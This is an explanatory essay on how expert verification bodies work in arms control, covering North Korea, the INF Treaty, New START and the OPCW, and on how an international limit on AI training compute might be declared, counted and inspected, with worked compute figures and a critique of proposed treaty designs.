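# Expert bodies for verifying arms limits and limits on AI training compute

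## What a verification body does

A verification body is an organisation, commission or panel of specialists that checks whether the parties to an agreement are keeping to it. Most existing ones come from arms control. Governments that agree to cap their missiles or give up their chemical weapons rarely trust each other to comply, so they also agree on who may inspect, what they may inspect, and who receives the results. In recent years some researchers have argued for an international limit on training compute, the total amount of calculation used to make an AI model. In 2023, for instance, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty with a worldwide cap. As of early December 2026 no such limit appears to be in force. Anyone who wants one has to explain how an outsider would know that a country was obeying it, and most of the relevant experience comes from arms control.

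### Four jobs

People use the word "verification" loosely, for at least four different jobs.

Monitoring is the collection of data. Inspectors count missiles, cameras record who opens a storeroom, and states watch each other from outside with their own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, which treaties call national technical means. Much monitoring starts from a declaration, a party's formal statement of what it holds, where, and what it does with it. Assessment means working out what the data show, such as how much plutonium a plant must have produced to leave the traces that inspectors found. A compliance judgement means reading the agreement and deciding whether the facts amount to a breach, a clerical error, or something the drafters didn't foresee. Verification in the strict sense ends there. The response that follows may be a request for an explanation, sanctions, withdrawal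 from the agreement, or no action.

In a dispute with North Korea in 1992 and 1993, specialists gathered and analysed the evidence, and government representatives decided whether the country had complied and how to respond. North Korea had told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Inspectors took samples at the site, and laboratory analysis pointed to several separations over several years, so there was probably more plutonium than North Korea had declared. North Korea then refused to let inspectors into two suspected waste sites. In April 1993 the agency's Board of Governors, made up of member states' representatives, found it in non-compliance. The matter went to the UN Security Council, which passed a resolution in May urging North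 Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions.

Monitoring and assessment worked rather well in North Korea, even though the country was trying to hide something. North Korea still kept whatever plutonium it had, but it is a mistake to blame the inspectors for that outcome, because the decision belonged to governments. Governments also commonly make the opposite mistake of announcing that inspectors have certified compliance when the inspectors reported only that they found no evidence of a violation.

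The line between reporting findings and judging compliance is not strict. Experts decide which discrepancies are worth reporting, and a pointed list of unanswered questions can come close to a verdict. Governments also press experts over wording. Still, the division explains much of what a body of specialists can achieve. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, written by independent scientists who do not speak for the UN, gives three purposes of verification: to detect non-compliance, to deter deliberate violations, and to let parties demonstrate that they are complying. Specialists can detect non-compliance, but deterrence also depends on whether a potential violator expects governments to act on the findings, which inspectors do not control.

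### Kinds of body

States have used several kinds of body for this work. They differ mainly in who employs the experts, what the experts may do, and how long the body lasts.

- A joint commission is a committee of delegations from the parties, which settles questions of compliance in private and usually by consensus. The United States and the Soviet Union created one for their missile agreements of 1972. The evidence comes from the parties themselves, through national technical means or through party-on-party inspection, in which the states bound by an agreement send their own officials to inspect each other.
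- An international inspectorate is a standing staff of inspectors who work for an international organisation and not for a state. The IAEA has one, and so does the organisation that oversees the ban on chemical weapons.
- A temporary disarmament mission has orders to find and remove one country's prohibited weapons and then to dissolve. The Security Council sent such a mission to Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991.
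- A sanctions panel is a handful of experts who investigate breaches of UN sanctions and report to the Security Council. They generally have no right to force their way into the country that they are investigating, and rely on what other governments, companies and public records can tell them.
- A scientific expert group works out whether and how something can be verified, often years before a treaty exists, and inspects nobody. Seismologists spent two decades in Geneva designing a network to detect nuclear tests before states concluded the test ban treaty of 1996.

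The Scientific Advisory Board's six-page paper on AI is very early preparatory work of the kind a scientific expert group does.

### Training compute, and why anyone would limit it

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the model gives better results on a large amount of example data. Each adjustment requires many steps of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition. Engineers call each arithmetic step a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it.

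AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors built for this kind of arithmetic. They sit by the thousand in data centres, which supply electricity, cooling and fast connections between the chips so that many of them can work on one job. Suppose that a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second (a million billion, a fair round figure for an advanced chip of the early 2020s), and that a developer runs 10,000 of them for 100 days at 40 per cent of their top speed. The total is

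10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

A thousand chips would reach the same total in 1,000 days. Training compute is a total amount of work, so a verifier has to know how long the hardware ran as well as what hardware was used. It also has to know the workload, or what the chips were doing, because chips that train a model can also be used to answer users' questions.

A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which an agreement forbids a training run or requires a declaration. The European Union's AI Act already has one, requiring developers to notify the European Commission if their models pass 10^25 FLOP. This rule applies to companies and doesn't cap training compute or require any state to limit its own training.

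Limits on AI training count computing operations, even though people worry about what a model can do, partly because the model itself is hard to check. The UN Scientific Advisory Board judges that methods for understanding the inner workings of AI systems are too weak to verify those workings reliably to another party, and even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models. Compute is a stand-in, and the Board gives five reasons for thinking it a good one. The most capable models need huge amounts of it, and the amount used in training has doubled roughly every six months for a decade, an increase of about a millionfold. It is detectable, because large data centres are hard to overlook. One party can keep it from another, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. It can be counted. Its supply is also highly concentrated, with a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, making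 about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

The argument from physical bulk seems solid, but the argument from concentration is weaker because governments are changing the market it describes. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers were ordering few of the American chips still available to them while China built up its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If that industry succeeds, a verifier that had planned to track chips from one company's factories would have to track them from several companies' factories, some of them in a country with strong reasons for secrecy.

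The Board concedes that compute is contested because it can be kept from others, and some states already use export controls to deny chips to rivals. In November, the week of the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened its controls again and extended them to data centres abroad where Chinese customers rent computing power. A Chinese official who hears an American proposal to register and track every AI chip could reasonably wonder whether its purpose is to verify limits or to deny chips to China.

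The Board thinks a verification body could check some things now or soon, including the amount of computing hardware, its rough location, and how much of it is used for training. It names four means: audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, hardware that reports on its own activity, and legal protection for whistleblowers. Its most developed proposal is a reporting system. Developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and companies that rent out computing capacity would confirm the notice before letting the training start.

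This could work quite well inside one country, though some of the largest developers own their data centres and so would check their own notices. The problem is worse between rival states, because the company doing the checking answers to the government whose compliance is in question. The Board accepts that self-reporting is no substitute for outside oversight, and it points out that renting capacity in another jurisdiction is another way around the system.

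The Board expects governments and firms to resist verification, because even the location or capacity of a computing site can reveal something of strategic value. It suggests several technical ways to reduce this conflict between verification and secrecy. Confidential computing, a feature of recent chips, lets two parties run code they have both reviewed without revealing their data to each other. A developer could keep its model private, and an examiner its test questions, although the Board doubts that the protection would hold against every state. Tamper-detecting power meters and monitors on the connections between chips could report energy use and communication patterns without showing what the chips were calculating. Designers could also build verification into the next generation of chips, or the parties could jointly build and guard neutral data centres for the most sensitive work.

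Nobody knows how soon any of this could be ready for use between hostile governments. The Board collected expert estimates for hardware-based verification that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. That range is too wide to base a treaty on, and the Board sensibly suggests starting with self-reporting and cryptographically protected records.

### Where matters stood in late 2026

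The United States and China lead the field, and a limit on training compute that left out either of them would not be worth much. Their leaders discussed AI more than once in 2026. In September American officials proposed a system for warning each other about AI incidents that threaten national security. Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and on 26 September the two governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents, along with a dialogue on risks and benefits that was to meet in November, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported. (The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", or SI, which can make the American and Chinese statements look more different than they are.)

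Neither the channel nor the dialogue provides for verification or enforcement. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps like those Washington and Moscow took during the Cold War to make accidents and misreadings less dangerous. They do not restrict anyone's AI development, and by her account they are not arms control. That seems right, because a verification body exists to check things a government might prefer not to mention, and a warning channel carries only what the government chooses to send.

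In the week of the Shenzhen summit, VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, cited a Reuters report that even the channel was not yet operating and that the two sides still relied on direct contact between senior officials. It was unclear what would count as an incident. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thought an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

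Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC the two had agreed that humans must always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement issued after the talks contained this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. They also had not settled which operations count as major. Without a text, a verification body would have nothing to judge compliance against. Even if the two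 governments wrote the agreement down and policed it, it would not limit training compute, because it is about the use of AI in war.

The September summit between Trump and Xi produced a promise to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between the American and Chinese militaries, a far more familiar subject than AI. In November the militaries were still trying to finalise a memorandum on accident prevention, and progress was slow, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Britain takes over the G20 presidency there, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes for a "pact" on AI safety at the next summit in November 2027. Few people know what form the pact would take, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary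 of reporting by Politico.

A more basic obstacle is that the American and Chinese governments would each have to learn a good deal more about their own companies' training runs before they could declare them to each other. No federal law requires American developers to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*. The main US centre for testing AI has a budget of 15 million dollars a year, compared with almost 90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has much more power over its companies, but it has split oversight of AI across several agencies, some of which lack the technical staff to carry it out.

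## Choosing the form of the body

Once the American and Chinese governments knew enough about their own companies' training runs to declare them, somebody would have to receive and check the declarations. Negotiators have three main options. The governments can inspect each other and take their disputes to a joint commission. They can found a new treaty organisation with its own international inspectorate. Or they can hand the work to an existing organisation, as states did in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which gave the eleven-year-old IAEA the job of checking that countries without nuclear weapons weren't building them.

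### What speaks for each form

Mutual inspection, in which the parties to a treaty inspect each other, is the quickest form to start. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, in December 1987, and their inspectors began work the following July. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which needed a new organisation, opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. This comparison slightly overstates the difference, because the convention also had to wait for 65 countries to ratify it. Mutual inspection is also fairly cheap, because each side sends officers it already employs. It can be thorough, because each side gets the same access it grants the other.

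Mutual inspection becomes unmanageable as membership grows. If every party inspects every other, n parties make n(n − 1) pairings of inspector and host, which is 2 for two parties and would be 37,056 for the 193 parties to the chemical weapons ban. An international inspectorate replaces all of these pairings with one staff. Its findings are also credible to more countries. A government's own inspectors can convince that government, which may be enough in a two-country agreement, but a third country has less reason to believe them, and the accused country can call their report propaganda.

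An existing organisation already has paid staff, legal immunities and working relations with its hosts. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*). It can work in Taiwan, which is not a party to the NPT, under an agreement between the IAEA, Taiwan and the United States. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) suggests copying that arrangement for AI because Taiwan has chip factories. But the IAEA's experts specialise in reactors and uranium, its members would have to agree to the AI work, and its disputes over Iran would carry over into that work.

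A limit on training compute falls between these cases. At first only the United States and China matter much. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. They think a US-China agreement without worldwide enforcement would hold only until the next country caught up, probably in a couple of years. So the body has to work for two countries that distrust each other from the start, and for many more soon afterwards.

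### What a count of treaties can show

Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, which studies nuclear disarmament, keeps a database of arms control agreements. At a research event in April 2026, two teams used 99 of its verification provisions, from agreements of 1959 to 2015. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found that the parties inspected each other under 58 of the 61 provisions in bilateral agreements. In multilateral agreements, the parties did so under 53 per cent of the provisions, a body created by the treaty inspected under 26 per cent, and an outside body inspected under 21 per cent.

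The bilateral figure is almost true by definition, because when two countries make an agreement, there is usually nobody else to inspect. The three exceptions are surprising. The 58 are also not independent choices, because the database counts provisions, which gives long treaties more weight than short ones, and because American and Soviet negotiators reused their own earlier texts. The multilateral figures are more informative, but they do not amount to an endorsement of international inspectorates.

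Party-on-party inspection is still the commonest arrangement among them. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, for example, lets its parties inspect one another's stations.

Chennery and colleagues also looked at challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of a suspected site, normally at another party's request. Institutional bodies, whether created by the treaty or borrowed from outside, were responsible for these inspections in 9 of 13 cases, though they account for only about a fifth of all provisions. This fits the idea that states want a neutral party to conduct the most accusatory kind of inspection. But 13 is a small number, and the count covers rights written into agreements, not how often anyone used them or whether the inspections found violations.

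Some of the results may depend on how the coders sorted the texts. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that all ten clauses in their data that forbid interference with national technical means are bilateral. Scher and colleagues find similar language in the test ban treaty of 1996, which is multilateral.

Two other patterns matter more for AI. Institutional inspectors tend to have access to wider areas, while parties inspecting each other concentrate on particular items. Institutional inspectors also use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, at eight or nine times the rate of party inspectors. Verifying limits on training compute requires something closer to continuous monitoring than to occasional visits.

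The two teams drew different advice from the same database. Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with bilateral agreements under which governments oversee AI laboratories, and preparing an international inspectorate for later. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think bilateral exchanges will be insufficient and recommend a purpose-built organisation. Neither recommendation follows from the counts, which record what states chose but not how well it worked. Judging how well it worked requires looking at how particular bodies operated.

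### How the two nuclear powers checked each other

Verification under the INF Treaty began with each side declaring all its missiles, launchers and related equipment as of 1 November 1987 (*INF Treaty Text*, 1987). Each side then updated the figures every six months and sent notifications between updates. It had to give at least 30 days' notice before it began destroying missiles, and report a missile's move within 48 hours of the move ending. The notifications went through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, communication offices that each government ran for the purpose. Missiles could be only at listed places or in transit between them, so a missile anywhere else was a violation, and nobody had to prove what it was doing there.

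Inspectors then checked the list on site. After baseline inspections in 1988, each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The two sides did much of the remaining checking by satellite, with some help from the country being observed. During the first three years, according to a history of the inspections published by the Federation of American Scientists, the United States could ask the Soviet Union up to six times a year to open the roofs of missile shelters and display the missiles in the open. The Soviet side had six hours to comply.

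The treaty's most unusual feature was its resident inspectors. Each side could still build a permitted missile with a stage that looked, from outside, like a stage of a banned one, and occasional visits could not establish which kind was leaving a factory. So in July 1988 a team of 24 Americans moved to Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union had assembled the banned SS-20 missile, and 21 Soviet inspectors moved to a former rocket motor plant at Magna, Utah. For up to 13 years, they could watch the gates around the clock and patrol the perimeter, but the Federation of American Scientists notes that they could not enter the plant. Inspectors could therefore check continuously for banned missiles while the rest of the factory's work stayed private. This is probably the closest Cold War precedent for posting foreign inspectors outside a data centre.

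The 2010 *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (New START) used a reduced version of the same system. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The parties exchanged a full database every six months and notified each other of changes. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, inspectors could make up to ten visits a year to operational bases, where they could choose a missile and confirm how many warheads it carried. They could make up to eight more a year to other sites, such as storage depots and bases the owner had declared closed.

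The total of 18 inspections was well below the 28 allowed by the 1991 START treaty. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* argues that this was no great loss, because one base inspection now did work that used to take two, and Russia had far fewer sites left to visit. That seems right, since the number of inspections is a poor measure of a verification system unless one also knows how many places could hide a violation.

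### What a commission can settle

Each of these agreements had a joint commission. The INF Treaty's was the Special Verification Commission. Arms Control Law's *The U.S.-Russian INF Treaty Dispute* (2016) quotes the treaty as allowing either side to convene the commission to "resolve questions relating to compliance" and to agree on improvements. The commission had little or no permanent staff. Each country sent a representative, a deputy and whatever advisers the meeting needed, and the representatives took turns chairing. They worked in confidence, but the documents they agreed on were public unless both sides preferred otherwise.

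Much of the commission's work was procedural. Inspectors carried out more than 200 inspections in 1988 under provisional procedures, while the commission was still negotiating its own rules. In December 1989 it produced a long memorandum with six annexes on equipment, notifications, and the housing, feeding and transport of inspectors. New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission, which normally met at least twice a year, did similar work. Its *Agreement Number 2* (2012), for example, fixed how much flight data each side would hand over from its missile launches. Without agreed rules on equipment, inspectors will spend their visit to a foreign base arguing about it.

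Consensus also let the parties correct problems quietly. The Standing Consultative Commission, set up for the 1972 missile agreements, dealt with several complaints in its first decade. American crews had put shelters over missile silos while working on them. The Soviet side objected that the shelters blocked its satellites' view, and the United States eventually made them smaller. When the Soviet Union fell behind in dismantling old launchers, it acknowledged the delay and caught up. Neither government had to confess to a violation in public or give up anything it badly wanted.

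The radar at Krasnoyarsk was a harder case. The 1972 treaty on missile defences required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country and face outwards, because an inland radar could help direct a defence against missiles. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction deep inside Siberia. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. The two delegations argued for years without result, because the commission could not reach a conclusion that the Soviet delegation rejected. The commission kept the complaint open until Soviet policy changed. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev's government, which wanted better relations, admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

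There was no such change in the dispute over the 9M729, a Russian cruise missile that the United States said had a forbidden range. American officials raised it in several meetings from 2013, and Russia denied any violation. In November 2016 the Special Verification Commission held its 30th session, its first since 2003 (Tabirian, 2016, *INF Special Verification Commission Session Held This Week*). The two sides made no progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The right to inspect had ended in 2001, so the Americans had to rely on intelligence they were reluctant to show in full. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

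A commission that works by consensus can therefore handle misunderstandings, sloppy work and small breaches that the offender is willing to stop, but not a party that wants to keep what it has built. In a paper from around 2020, the U.S. State Department claims that Moscow's compliance has closely followed the state of relations, worsening in times of tension and improving in times of calm. The department was Moscow's accuser, so its account deserves some suspicion, but the fate of New START suggests that inspections follow the same pattern.

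The United States and Russia stopped New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume, saying that Western travel restrictions kept its inspectors from working on equal terms. It then called off a meeting of the treaty's commission, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty. Russia said it would stay within the limits, but the United States could no longer check the warheads on a chosen missile, and it withheld its own data and notifications in response. The treaty could be extended only once, by up to five years beyond its original ten, so it expired in February 2026. An international inspectorate can also be refused access, as the IAEA was in North Korea. But when the parties inspect each other, the natural response to being refused access is to refuse it in return, and the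 whole system can stop within months.

### The chemical weapons organisation

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, is the usual model for a treaty organisation. It has three main organs. All members sit in the Conference of the States Parties, which normally meets once a year and sets policy and the budget. The Conference elects an Executive Council of 41 members for two-year terms. Council seats are divided among the world's regions, and some are reserved for countries with large chemical industries. A Technical Secretariat under a Director-General employs the inspectors, receives declarations and does the daily work.

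The OPCW prefers consensus, but if its members cannot agree on a matter of substance, they can decide it by a two-thirds majority. In 2018 the Conference voted, over Russia's opposition, to let the secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. A joint commission that included Russia could not have made that decision.

A member that suspects another of a violation can demand a challenge inspection, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council, at least 31 of the 41 members, vote within 12 hours to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that vote. The rule protects countries against frivolous requests without giving the suspect a veto. Governments may still be afraid to make a request, but the institution doesn't add to that problem.

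Members have to keep funding such an organisation even in years when it has little to do, and a country can put a good deal of diplomatic effort into winning Council seats and votes. Two rivals that want to compare figures about their data centres next year will not need much of this structure.

### Designs for AI

MIRI's draft agreement, the most detailed of the AI proposals, resembles the OPCW in broad outline. A Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General, would track chips, monitor their use, receive declarations and propose changes to the rules. In an emergency, the Director-General could immediately lower a compute threshold for 30 days. An Executive Council, initially consisting of the United States and China, would sit above the Technical Body.

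The resemblance to the IAEA is weaker in the details. The two Council members would decide by consensus, and each could veto anything the Technical Body did. Scher and colleagues liken the Council to "the NPT's Board of Governors", but that board belongs to the IAEA, has 35 members and can decide by vote. The two parties would also do much of the checking themselves, by inspecting each other within an international body. Training runs large enough to need permission, but below the threshold for an outright ban, would require written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The Technical Body would pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to both governments to help them run their own verification. The reasoning, which is hard to dispute, is that neither government would trust anyone else's conclusions.

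The draft's rule on challenge inspections is its weakest part. Scher and colleagues model it on the chemical weapons ban, with access within 24 hours and up to 20 inspections a year in any one country. But they require the Executive Council to approve each inspection by consensus. If China suspected a site in Nevada, the United States would have to vote for the inspection. A ruling that either country had broken the agreement would also need that country's consent. The draft thus reproduces the deadlock over the Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile, in a field that changes much faster than either technology.

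Scher and colleagues do provide a way around a blocked Council. Each party could act on its own evidence, and as a last resort the draft permits "Protective Actions" that include sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware, with a review by the Council. Combining a Council that can be blocked with permission for such attacks seems dangerous, because a country that can't get an inspection has few options between doing nothing and taking drastic action. A verification body is supposed to provide those options.

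Governments can be reluctant to accuse a powerful rival, or a rival's friend, of a violation. To address this, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose an organisation with institutions like the OPCW's and a monitoring system like the nuclear test ban's network of sensors. Verification would have three layers. The first would be continuous monitoring through electricity data, chip export records, patterns in cloud computing use, and whatever data companies volunteered. The second would be on-site inspection, either routine or in response to something odd. The third would be a challenge right that an anomaly in the data could trigger automatically, so that no government had to make the accusation.

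Automatic triggers are a good idea in principle, and they would suit AI better than chemical weapons because computing leaves a measurable trail of electricity and equipment. But somebody has to decide what counts as an anomaly, and the parties will fight over that definition instead. A threshold sensitive enough to catch a hidden training run could also send inspectors to many data centres that have broken no rules. Much of the data would come from the governments under suspicion. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also acknowledge that AI changes on a cycle of 6 to 24 months, so the organisation would have to keep revising its procedures, whereas chemical inspectors have been able to keep theirs largely unchanged since 1997.

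The phrase "IAEA for AI" covers several ideas, few of which involve giving the job to the IAEA itself. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) offers one of the fuller versions, an International AI Agency that would write safety standards, monitor compliance, and spread the benefits of AI to its members. It would grow in stages out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes, and would try remote monitoring before sending inspectors to data centres. Belfield contrasts this agency, which like the IAEA would look at particular companies and facilities, with a proposal to certify whole countries' regulatory systems, as international aviation bodies do.

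Critics of the comparison say that governments don't agree on the danger, that software is too intangible to inspect, and that the IAEA has failed anyway. Belfield answers that testing AI models will produce evidence about the danger, that training needs enormous physical plants, and that most assessments of the IAEA are favourable. The reply about physical plants is the strongest of the three, at least while the most capable models need so much hardware. The reply about testing is more optimistic, because governments can see the same test results and still disagree about how much risk to accept.

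A more basic problem for a compute limit is that Belfield's agency would promote the development of advanced AI and make it safer, so it would need a different mandate before it could police a cap. It would also rely on access to chips as an incentive, since only countries with an approved regulatory system could import the best ones. That incentive is weaker for a country that can make its own, as China hopes to.

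A joint US-China secretariat would be much smaller, a permanent office with staff from both countries that kept the declarations, arranged visits and prepared meetings of a joint commission. Argentina and Brazil have had a similar body for nuclear material since 1991. The secretariat would offer more continuity than the American and Soviet commissions did, and would give both delegations a single set of figures to argue from, but it would not remove the veto. If the two governments agreed on something for it to verify, this design could also start soonest, because the dialogue they announced in September could set up the office without waiting for a worldwide treaty.

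### Who would hold the authority

Most of these designs give a few states a great deal of power. Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese inspectors could refuse a training run in India or France, and the two governments would see all the information the Technical Body collected about everyone else. Countries that stayed out could not get the chips. The NPT shows the risk of such an unequal arrangement. It put the burden of inspection on countries without nuclear weapons and left the arsenals of the five recognised nuclear powers largely uninspected. India called the bargain discriminatory, refused to join, and went on to build the bomb.

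Scher and colleagues reply that the arrangement reflects the lead the two countries already have, that a small Council can change the rules quickly, and that they expect to add members. In response to the charge that the agreement would help authoritarian governments, they argue that an uncontrolled race is worse because it could leave perhaps ten people or fewer in control of the world's most powerful technology. That is a fair argument for having an agreement, but it doesn't show that two governments should run it.

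A better reply to the complaint of discrimination is that the draft, unlike the NPT, exempts nobody. The United States and China would face the same formal limits as everyone else, and would bear a large part of the burden because they own so much of the hardware. But only these two countries could block inspections of themselves, so the limits would constrain other countries more.

Widening the Council would make it fairer and would also let it use the OPCW's rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects. That rule needs enough members to outvote the accused state and its allies, whereas a two-member council can only agree or deadlock. The United States and China may well insist on a veto over the rules and the budget, and refusing would probably be foolish. A veto over inspections on their own territory is much harder to defend, and a Council with a dozen or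 more members could work without it.

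## Defining the limit and counting what is declared

Inspectors need a quantity they can measure and an amount of it that matters. A promise not to build dangerous AI specifies neither. Nuclear inspectors had the same problem. Countries promise not to make bombs, but it would be too late if inspectors waited until there was a bomb to find, so the IAEA counts plutonium and uranium. The nearest equivalents for AI are chips and the time they spend running.

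### How the IAEA chose its numbers

The basic unit is the significant quantity, which the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines as roughly the amount of material from which the making of a bomb "cannot be excluded". For plutonium, it is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Less enriched uranium needs more processing before it can be used in a weapon, so the figure rises to 75 kilograms of uranium-235.

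These amounts include the material a bomb-maker would lose in manufacture. Critics have argued since the 1990s that a skilled designer could manage with far less than 8 kilograms of plutonium, and the Nagasaki bomb used about 6. The IAEA has kept its figures anyway, and its 2001 glossary lists the same ones. One argument for keeping them is that they determine how many containers inspectors open, so every change means planning the inspections again.

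The agency also sets timeliness goals, the periods within which inspectors should notice that a significant quantity is missing. It bases them on estimates of how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a weapon: 7 to 10 days for plutonium that is already metal, one to three months for plutonium still in spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The goals in the 2001 glossary are one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. The one-month goal looks like a compromise, since a state that already had the metal could finish the parts in well under a month. The agency still cites it, however. After attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 interrupted inspections, the IAEA (2025) reminded Tehran in a letter on 30 July that the goal for highly enriched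 uranium was one month.

To find out whether anything has gone, inspectors use a material balance, which is ordinary stocktaking. The operator divides a plant into areas and periodically closes the books on each one:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

If a store starts the year with 100 fuel assemblies, receives 20 and ships 30, it should hold 90. An inspector who counts 89 has found a problem. For countable items like these, the difference between the records and the count should be zero. A plant that handles powders and liquids is expected to show some difference, because every weighing and every chemical sample is slightly off.

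In a large plant, a small measurement error can amount to a lot of plutonium. The Rokkasho reprocessing plant in northern Japan, which is meant to extract plutonium from spent fuel, has a planned throughput of 800 tonnes of uranium a year, according to *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant*. Greenpeace's *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk* (2002) put its possible output at 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1 per cent when such a plant closes its balance. One per cent of 8,000 kilograms is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, so the loss of a single significant quantity would be indistinguishable from ordinary measurement error. Greenpeace campaigns against nuclear power, but for the annual balance, its warning that tens of kilograms could vanish unnoticed is consistent with the IAEA's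 figure.

The same 1 per cent error mattered much less at Japan's smaller plant at Tokai. The plant separated 259 kilograms of plutonium in 2004, according to *Data* by CNIC, a Japanese group critical of the country's plutonium programme, so the error would be under 3 kilograms. CNIC points out that small yearly gaps can still add up to a significant quantity over several years. Balancing the accounts every month helps, because the error then applies only to that month's plutonium, but it helps less if a badly calibrated instrument is wrong in the same direction every time.

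The Japanese government answers that the balance is not the only safeguard, since inspectors also have seals and cameras. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container since the last visit, though it doesn't lock the container. Metal seals do this through unique marks, and fibre-optic seals through an electronic log of every time the loop was broken. Cameras watch the places where material could leave. Together, seals and cameras let inspectors rely on an earlier count instead of measuring everything again. A broken seal or failed camera doesn't prove theft, so inspectors measure the material again to check.

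### Counting operations

The matching sum for training compute is

FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the number of operations a second in the manufacturer's specification, and utilisation is the share of it that the chip achieves on a real job. Take a limit of 10^26 FLOP and, as before, chips that run at 40 per cent of a peak of 10^15 operations a second. Each chip does 4 × 10^14, so the limit corresponds to

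10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.

A site with 100,000 chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. A run of that size takes about 29,000 chip-days, which is 29 days on 1,000 chips or seven hours on 100,000.

The approval and monitoring that their draft requires for smaller runs would begin at 10^22 FLOP, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites. The H100 is an Nvidia chip with about the peak speed assumed here, and 16 of them cost around 500,000 dollars in 2025. The same sum gives the time needed to reach each level:

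| Chips | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 495 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

The draft's numbers are reasonably consistent with each other. An owner of 16 unmonitored chips could pass the monitoring level in under three weeks but would need five years to reach the banned level. A hundred such owners who pooled their chips could in principle reach the banned level in 18 days.

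The table also shows why the IAEA's timetable wouldn't work for limits on training compute. At a site with 100,000 chips, monthly visits might be barely frequent enough for a limit of 10^26, but the site could break a limit of 10^24 in several hours. Governments also have time to respond to a theft of plutonium, because it needs work before it becomes a weapon, whereas a model can be used and copied on the day its training ends. Inspectors would need a continuous record of the chips' work, or each site would have to hold few enough chips that it couldn't break the limit between visits.

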